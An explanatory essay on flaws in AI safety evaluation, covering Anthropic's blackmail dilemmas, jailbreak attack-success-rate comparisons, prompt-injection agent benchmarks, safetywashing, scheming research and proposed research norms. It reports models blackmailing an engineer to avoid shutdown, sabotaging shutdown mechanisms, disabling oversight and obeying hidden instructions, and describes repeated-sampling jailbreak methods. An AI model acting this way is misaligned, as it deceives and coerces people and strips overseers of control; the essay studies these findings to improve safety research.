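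A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, which would make a good score weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Several defenses with good reported scores have failed under stronger tests.

### Training on the test

A benchmark is least informative when developers have trained the model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its researchers then tried to train this behavior out.

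Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the test. In each one, an assistant had a strong goal and could achieve it unethically, but did not. This training reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the assistant's choice, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

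Training on cases similar to the test dilemmas nearly eliminated misbehavior on those dilemmas but did not reduce it in a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training examples it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

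Training examples that were less similar to the test worked better. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of them produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model also did better on the audit. Of the data preparation steps the researchers then tested, the most important was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

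The team tried many versions of the training data and used the dilemmas to compare them, so the lowest rates are probably partly due to selection. The audit is better evidence because it was less similar to the training data. Kutasov and colleagues say that the 0 percent rate Claude Opus 4.5 achieved on the dilemmas does not guarantee safety in other situations.

### Comparing attack success rates

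In red teaming, testers attack a system to find its faults. Researchers often summarize the results as an attack success rate and use it to claim that one model is safer, or one attack stronger, than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these comparisons are often meaningless because the rates measure different things.

The term "attack success rate" is misleading because it usually means the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported an 89 percent success rate for its own method against a Llama 2 model and 31 percent for an older method. The new method drew 392 answers to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the older method drew only one. If each attempt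 independently has a 1 percent chance of working, at least one of 392 will work 98 percent of the time.

They also measured how often repeating a plain request, without any attack, produces a harmful answer. They took 160 requests from a study that had compared 17 attack methods and drew 50 answers to each from a small Llama 2 model, using a setting that made the answers more random. Their judge found at least one harmful answer for 83 percent of the requests. The original study had allowed its attacks about 50 tries, and the best attack reached 88 percent, but it had tried each plain request only once, with a success rate of 31 percent. The two studies used different judges, so 83 and 88 percent are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the gap between 31 and 88 percent may come from the extra tries, which the original study could not detect because it did not repeat the plain requests.

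Scores also depend on the choice of requests. Some of the 160 were not harmful, such as one asking for advice on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's rules and found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, might in seven, and would not in two. A model that answered all ten would have a 100 percent attack success rate on them, though only one answer would clearly break the rules.

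Judges add errors of their own, and the errors can differ between models. The measured success rate is, on average,

t × a + f × (1 − a)

where a is the true rate, t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against two models. If the judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers from one model and wrongly flags 30 percent of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 0.60. If the figures for the other model are 76 and 16 percent, the measured rate is 0.46. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on both models, but the second one looks safer.

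This happens in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Moving a judge's cut-off also changes the rates, as it did in the misalignment studies. Researchers who know t and f for each model can correct the measured rate by subtracting f and dividing by t − f, which gives 0.50 for both models in the example. Few jailbreaking studies report the judge's errors separately for each model.

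A high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test either. Kaur considers what to conclude when an attack fails. If the attack works on 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, one failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it also works on 85 percent of acceptable models, perhaps because the judge too often labels responses harmful, even five independent failures divide the odds by less than eight. These rates are illustrative. To measure the real ones, a lab would have to try the attack on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable, and developers almost never report doing so.

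### Weak models that look safe

A model that refuses every request will pass any test that counts only harmful actions. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues analyzed, 24 measure only safety. Twelve report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them into one score, and one tests whether agents refuse legitimate requests.

An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. Suppose two agents each try to follow malicious instructions half of the time, but one finishes 40 percent of the tasks it tries and the other 90 percent. The weaker agent completes the attacker's task 20 percent of the time and the stronger one 45 percent, so the weaker one appears more than twice as safe. If its developer makes it more capable, its measured safety will fall even if it is no more willing to obey an attacker. Li and colleagues cite a web-agent test whose developers described the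 agents' apparent resistance as "security by incompetence".

Benchmarks can also rank the same models very differently. Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys hidden instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks ethical or legal limits to meet a target. The table gives the percentage of unsafe results for five of the models.

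| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92 | 42 | 16 |

The overall agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement. InjecAgent contributed little to this result because ten models tied at zero. Some disagreement is reasonable, since a model can refuse harmful users and still be easy to trick.

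Three models resisted every InjecAgent attack but gave in to every AgentDojo attack, which is harder to explain because both benchmarks test the same risk. Li and colleagues believe that these capable agents do follow hidden instructions, and note that AgentDojo's settings mostly rank the models alike. But a scoring mistake could also produce that agreement, because it would affect every setting in the same way. The study calculated AgentDojo's attack rate as 1 minus a security score. If the software had recorded a successful attack as a 1, the safest models would appear the most vulnerable. This is only a possibility, which reading a few transcripts would confirm or rule out.

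### Safety scores that follow ability

On other benchmarks, more capable models score as safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to test this across many safety benchmarks. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

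| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 0.29 |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

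Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to models' ability or to the computing used to train them. A company could therefore raise its ETHICS score by training a bigger model and report this as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, even if the company doesn't intend to mislead.

An improvement can still be useful when the correlation is high, since people benefit when a model repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the cause. But the score is poor evidence that a safety method worked, and the problem may shrink as models improve without any special effort. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a meaningless test would also have one. Ren's group studied models from 2024 and earlier, and these correlations, like other findings about language models, may not hold for newer ones.

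Sometimes a different formula makes a safety measure much less correlated with general capability. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of it, adds a term for calibration errors to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Its correlation with accuracy on a broad exam-style test was 0.96. When Ren and colleagues used a measure based on the calibration term alone, the correlation fell to 0.20.

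### The case for keeping imperfect benchmarks

Kaur accepts most of these criticisms but rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. For common failures, a modest test can be strong evidence. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, the odds that its failure rate is one in 100 rather than one in 200 fall by a factor of nearly 14. For rare failures the same result is almost useless, since the odds of one in 1,000 against one in 2,000 fall by only 23 percent. Even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer would not halve the odds of a failure rate below about one in 70,000 against a rate half as high. Kaur therefore wants developers to rely on other evidence for the rarest harms instead of building ever larger benchmarks.

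A test that finds a failure is useful even if its score isn't meaningful. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize comparisons of success rates, but they value red teaming for proving that a harmful behavior is possible and for finding unexpected faults. One harmful answer that others can reproduce shows that a model can produce it, however many attempts it took.

Anthropic's blackmail test was artificial and had only a few scenarios, but it exposed a weakness in how the company trained its models. Kutasov and colleagues traced the failures largely to the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and included hardly any tasks where the model uses tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations made the model's behavior in the dilemmas improve faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

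## What the errors cost safety research and how to prevent them

A misleading safety score does little harm until someone acts on it. Untested practices can harm safety research by falsely reassuring people, falsely alarming them, drawing effort to effects that exist only in the experimental set-up, directing remedies at the wrong cause, and influencing companies and governments before anyone has checked the result. There is some evidence for each of these harms, though its quality varies, and nobody has measured the total. That would require knowing how many safety claims are wrong, who relied on them, and what those people would otherwise have done.

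### Why a wrong safety claim can cost more

A useless trick in a commercial product mostly wastes computing power. The product still works, and if it doesn't, users complain. But if a team wrongly concludes that a model never deceives its users, the developer may release the model, and nothing corrects the mistake until the model deceives someone.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, traces the difference to two features of safety work. Ordinary research shows that a system can do something, while safety research often has to show that a system will not do something, even when people provoke it. Ordinary research also reports average performance, while safety depends on the worst cases. If a model passes 99.9 percent of a test, a safety researcher learns more from the 0.1 percent it failed than from the score.

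Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous habit, and that a test catches the habit 80 percent of the time and never flags a harmless model. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percent. Now suppose that a copied setting weakens the test, so that it catches the habit only 30 percent of the time. The chance after a clean result is then about 7 percent. The two reports would read the same, but the second leaves more than three times the risk.

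Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a model fails less than once in a billion requests would take about three billion independent tests without a failure. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, because AI researchers have neither long accident records nor a list of the ways a model can fail. Navaie takes from it the principle that a safety claim should have more evidence behind it when being wrong would do more harm.

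### What the errors have cost so far

Privacy research provides one of the clearest cases of false reassurance. A paper that won an award at ICML in 2022 reported that a technique called data condensation could train accurate models while protecting the private data behind them. According to *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that a widely used older method beat it. One of the assumptions in the award-winning paper's proof was also stronger than the result it was supposed to prove. The false claim is well documented, but Schaeffer and colleagues do not report that it exposed anyone's private data.

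False alarms can damage a field's credibility. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim, but his recordings of every exchange between Nim and the trainers showed that the trainers were prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, and he may have just kept signing until food arrived. After Terrace published his findings, funders abandoned the whole line of research.

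Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes and missing control conditions. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" before giving it an opportunity to disable an oversight mechanism. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support strong claims either way, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously. AI safety research has not collapsed as ape-language research did, so the comparison illustrates a possible harm rather than one that has been measured.

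Schaeffer and colleagues describe a more recent false alarm. Several papers, one of them in *Nature*, suggested that future models would deteriorate quickly as they trained on earlier models' output. The researchers had trained each new model only on the previous model's output. When others mixed in real data, as developers do, the models deteriorated little or not at all. Several members of Schaeffer's team wrote the papers reporting those later results, so their account is not neutral.

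A true observation can still lead to the wrong remedy if researchers misread its cause. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. If the models did this to survive, developers would need to change how they train them, but if the instructions were unclear, a better prompt might be enough. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's set-up and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

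Palisade's researchers agree that the behavior comes mainly from a drive to complete tasks, and say they never attributed it to a wish to survive. But in their own tests, the clearer instruction did not eliminate the behavior. Their later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Both the wording and the position of the instruction mattered. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A developer who dismissed the behavior as a matter of wording might therefore still have a problem. Neither group describes a developer who applied the wrong remedy.

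Anthropic trained Claude on examples resembling its blackmail test. It later traced much of the problem to its safety training, which had included almost no tool use.

Some figures exist for the effort spent on puzzling results, though not for safety research in particular. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) examines three famous puzzles. In "double descent", a network's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as the network grows. In "grokking", a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. The "lottery ticket hypothesis" holds that a large network contains a small one that could have learned just as well alone.

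By June 2025 the three papers that introduced these puzzles had 7,272 citations, and 149 papers at the NeurIPS 2024 conference mentioned at least one puzzle. These counts are weak evidence of how much effort was wasted, because a mention can be a single sentence. Grokking appears mostly on small artificial datasets, and attempts to produce it in realistic settings have failed. But Jeffares and van der Schaar credit research on the puzzles with useful by-products, such as better ways to measure a network's progress during training.

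Some errors stay in the literature because nobody goes back to check them. In 2020 an influential OpenAI paper on learning from human feedback gave a formula for how far a model's answers shift when someone always picks the best of several. The paper presented the formula as exact, but it gives only a loose upper bound. Later studies relied on it to examine what happens when training pushes a model too hard toward a high reward. Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked whether the correct value changes those studies' conclusions.

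The evidence is weakest for the errors' effect on decisions. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that flawed papers can spread "false impressions of AI safety", and Summerfield and colleagues expect claims about scheming to influence policy, but neither group traces a particular decision to a result that later failed. Companies seldom publish which experiments they based a release decision on, so outsiders could rarely establish such a link even if it existed.

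### How rarely alignment papers cite an outside check

Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems' goals and behavior compatible with what people want. Four were about training models on human feedback, three about red teaming and safety tests, two about interpretability, and one about robustness to attack. Navaie checked each paper for five practices.

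| Practice | Papers, out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stating limitations or remaining risks | 9 | 60–98% |
| Reporting worst cases or deliberate attacks | 4 | 17–69% |
| Openness about data, code and methods | 1 | 2–40% |
| Complete reporting of results | 1 | 2–40% |
| Citing an independent check of the central claim | 0 | 0–28% |

An independent check could be a replication, an outside audit or a red-team test by another group. The upper limit for a count of zero comes from the formula

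z² / (n + z²)

where n is the number of papers and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With ten papers this gives 3.84 / 13.84, or 27.8 percent. Navaie concludes that independent checks cannot be common in alignment research.

The sample is very small, and only Navaie coded it. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in reading the papers. If Navaie overlooked one citation, the interval becomes 2 to 40 percent. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is under way.

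The measure is also strict, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own result. Several groups have now repeated the original experiment on emergent misalignment, but the paper that first reported it could not have cited their work. The pilot is therefore better evidence that researchers publish before anyone else has checked their results than that the results stay unchecked. Nearly all the papers stated their limitations, which is reassuring, but the standard was easy to meet because any section that went beyond boilerplate counted.

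Navaie also scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on eight principles of good practice. A second coder scored three of them and agreed with Navaie on 83 percent of the scores. Navaie describes the scores for independent verification as "near zero" in every group of papers, but the accompanying table shows averages of 0.75 for the papers on human feedback, 1 for those on interpretability and those on robustness, and 0 only for those on red-teaming. A score of 1 means that a team checked its own work thoroughly but nobody else did. Full reporting and structured accounts of uncertainty scored zero in all four groups.

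### What each remedy catches and costs

No single precaution catches every kind of error, and the prices vary enormously.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning budgets | A baseline that loses because nobody tuned it | A budget too small for the method that is harder to tune | As many tuning runs for the baseline as for the new method |
| Several seeds | Luck between runs | Luck in the choice of data, and errors that all the runs share | The cost of training, multiplied by the number of seeds |
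| Negative controls | A method that finds something when there is nothing to find | Errors that the control does not trigger | Often one extra condition |
| Ablation of inherited settings | An effect that a copied setting creates or hides | Settings that matter only in combination | At least one run per setting |
| Preregistration | Questions or cut-offs chosen after seeing the answers | A poor design that the researchers fixed in advance | Hours of writing and little computing |
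| Replication by another team | Mistakes in the original code, data or judgment | Assumptions that both teams share | Up to the price of the original study |
| Replication by AI agents | Missing files, mismatches between paper and code, some false claims | Anything the agent cannot run or misunderstands | From a few dollars to thousands per paper |

A fine-tuning study that trains a model once on harmful data and once on harmless data needs two runs. Adding an odd but harmless dataset as a negative control makes three. With five seeds and three learning rates for each dataset, the total is 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 runs. Testing different training lengths adds no runs, because the researchers can save copies of the model during training and score each one, as Schreiber and Goldstein did.

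Forty-five runs are feasible with a small open model but perhaps not with a very large one. A group with less computing power could run all five seeds at one learning rate and a single seed at each of the other two, which takes 21 runs. It would miss cases where the effect of the learning rate depends on the seed but still learn far more than from the original two runs.

Negative controls usually offer the most benefit for the effort. The random-network tests of interpretability tools needed no new theory, and they changed how researchers could interpret a high score. Testing on new material also takes little effort when an experiment involves no training. Liu and colleagues needed only 2,560 answers to repeat their prompt experiment with new sets of harmful advice, and their conclusion held under three ways of counting a bad answer.

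Preregistration means publishing the questions and the method of analysis before running the experiment. It can prevent results like the best-known rate in the emergent misalignment study, which came from questions the team picked after seeing the answers and was more than three times the rate on the preregistered questions. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend it for research on deep learning's puzzles too, to test competing explanations properly.

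Replication by another team or by AI agents can catch mistakes that the original researchers missed. Another team can replicate an experiment quickly if it needs only access to a model. A participant in a project sprint at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, set out to replicate Palisade's shutdown experiment in one week. Replicating a study that trains large models could cost as much as the original.

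AI agents make it cheaper to reproduce papers. ICML 2026 Agent Repro, the public effort to reproduce ICML papers, offered $20 credits to the first 750 participants who asked, so the credits cost at most $15,000. That is less than the cost of two full reruns at the median price in SAI's audit. According to Plushcap's summary of the results, some of the papers' authors confirmed problems that participants found and began to correct them.

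When an agent fails to reproduce a result, someone still has to find out why. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) used an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol to check 2,190 claims in 20 papers on cancer statistics. The agent reproduced 77.4 percent of them and came close on another 3.5 percent. Of the 420 failures, 60 percent came from problems with the data, 11 percent from analyses that the papers did not describe fully, and 11 percent from the agent's own errors. Counting failures alone would have made the papers look worse than they were. Falck and colleagues do not treat any of their own agent's failures as a sign of problems in the original research.

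These remedies test whether researchers applied a method correctly, but a correctly applied method can still answer the wrong question. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, argue that researchers should also examine a study's assumptions, concepts and conclusions. They give the example of systems meant to infer a person's character from a photograph of their face. Using twenty seeds and a well-tuned baseline would not make such a study valid, because its premise is false. Similarly, if a benchmark for "deception" measures how well a model follows confusing instructions, repeating it more carefully only measures instruction-following more precisely.

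### A proposed code for safety research

Navaie's larger aim is a code of conduct with eight principles, including preregistration, full reporting of failed experiments, independent verification, red teaming and a running list of known uncertainties. The code would make the evidence for a claim easy for others to inspect and challenge. It would not certify that a system is safe, because no finite set of tests can do that for a general-purpose model.

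The requirements grow with what depends on the claim:

| Type of claim | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Early ideas | Label guesses as guesses, list the uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest |
| Experimental results meant to guide research | Plan the analysis in advance, report null results and release what others need for a replication |
| Claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Add an independent replication or attack, a red-team report and an audit of the uncertainties |
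| Claims used to justify a release or a government decision | Follow all eight principles |

Some material is too dangerous or commercially valuable to publish, so the code has four levels of disclosure. Researchers can publish everything, remove sensitive details, share the material only with vetted outsiders, or delay its release. A committee with an outside member would have to sign each decision to withhold something and set a date to review it. Others could then replicate studies that nobody should post in full.

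A laboratory that adopted the code alone would do extra work while its competitors moved faster. Navaie therefore wants conferences to require independent checks for the strongest claims, funders to spend 5 to 10 percent of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent results, and regulators to build the requirements into existing rules. Such funding could cover checks that no single laboratory has much reason to pay for, such as the missing search for AdamW's best learning rate.

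### A conference track for refutations

Reviewers cannot do this checking before publication. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, an average of more than four each (ICLR, 2026). Schaeffer and colleagues point out that reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, while finding and proving a deep flaw usually takes much longer.

Critics have few good ways to correct a published paper. Conferences generally have no process for attaching a correction, and nobody can force the authors to withdraw the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new optimizer had beaten a badly tuned baseline. The researcher posted the finding on Twitter instead of writing a paper, because they thought the field would not value one. Published critiques may also get little attention. One response to a famous paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered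 to fool a network) has 2 percent as many citations as the original.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the main conferences create a track for refutations and critiques. Reviewers would ask whether a critique is correct, whether it concerns a central claim, and whether it helps the field. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticizes. The track would also accept critiques of papers whose results are reproducible but don't support their conclusions. This matters here because rerunning the code for random rewards would reproduce the gain without showing what caused it.

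Some claims are too vague to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini on InstaHide, a method for hiding private training data. Its inventors called it private "without ever saying what that means", so no attack could count as breaking it. A safety claim is also too vague to refute if it does not say which behavior is absent and under what conditions.

NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track, but no major machine learning conference appears to have adopted it. The closest equivalent is the reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the track is an experiment and is open to failures to reproduce a result as well as confirmations. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept each paper, and the papers do not appear in the conference proceedings.

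The ML Reproducibility Challenge, which runs the track, also wants studies that test whether a claim holds in new settings, so it covers part of what Schaeffer and colleagues asked for. But submissions must concern papers published in leading conferences and journals since 2025. This rule excludes critiques of older beliefs and of safety results that a company published only on its own website.

Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a group that reported breaking a defense against adversarial examples and later had to revise its claims because of errors in its own experiments. Letting the original authors respond reduces this risk but does not remove it.

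### Objections and replies

Most safety researchers have much less computing power than the companies whose models they study, and running five seeds takes five times as much training as running one. If a small group has to spend its whole budget confirming one result, it will study fewer dangers, and rules that only rich laboratories can afford would strengthen those laboratories. Navaie accepts this and asks for shared testing tools, computing credits and grants for replication. Many of the remedies also take little time or computing. Preregistration takes hours, and a negative control often takes one run. A group that can run only one seed can say so and make a weaker claim.

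The urgency of safety research makes errors harder to prevent. Models change every few months, so a finding that takes a year to confirm may describe a model that nobody uses any more. Nguyen notes that most successful results in deep learning have come from exploring what works rather than from confirming predictions. Hu and Tang's automated loops also did better with a loose rule for accepting changes than with a strict one. A single reproducible example may be enough to justify publishing a warning about a new danger, and Summerfield and colleagues agree that releasing preliminary findings early can be useful.

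The evidence required for a result should depend on how the result will be used. An engineer who accepts a useless change loses little, because the next benchmark still measures the whole system, but someone who decides to release a model based on one experiment has no such check. For this reason, Navaie's code sets almost no requirements for early ideas. As the argument over shutdown shows, a quick result labeled as preliminary can also attract replications sooner than a polished one, provided that readers and journalists continue to describe it as preliminary.

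Any of these rules can become a ritual. Authors can run three seeds because reviewers expect three, without asking whether three are enough to detect the effect. In its 2026 guidelines for the track on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper. That encourages honesty, but it also means the questions alone enforce little.

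Navaie's main defense is random checking. If a conference audits 5 percent of accepted papers, a laboratory that publishes 20 has a 64 percent chance of at least one audit. The code would also require a lottery to choose some of the strongest claims for independent verification, so that authors could not steer checkers toward their best work. Navaie concedes that well-funded groups might still produce convincing paperwork for weak research.

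Nobody has yet shown that the code improves research. Navaie tested only whether people can apply its scoring system, and proposes a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory uses the code for one group of projects but not for another and compares the results. Until someone runs that trial, the main argument for adopting the code is that similar rules have succeeded in aviation and medicine. That is a reason to try it, but superstitions can also survive on this kind of indirect evidence.
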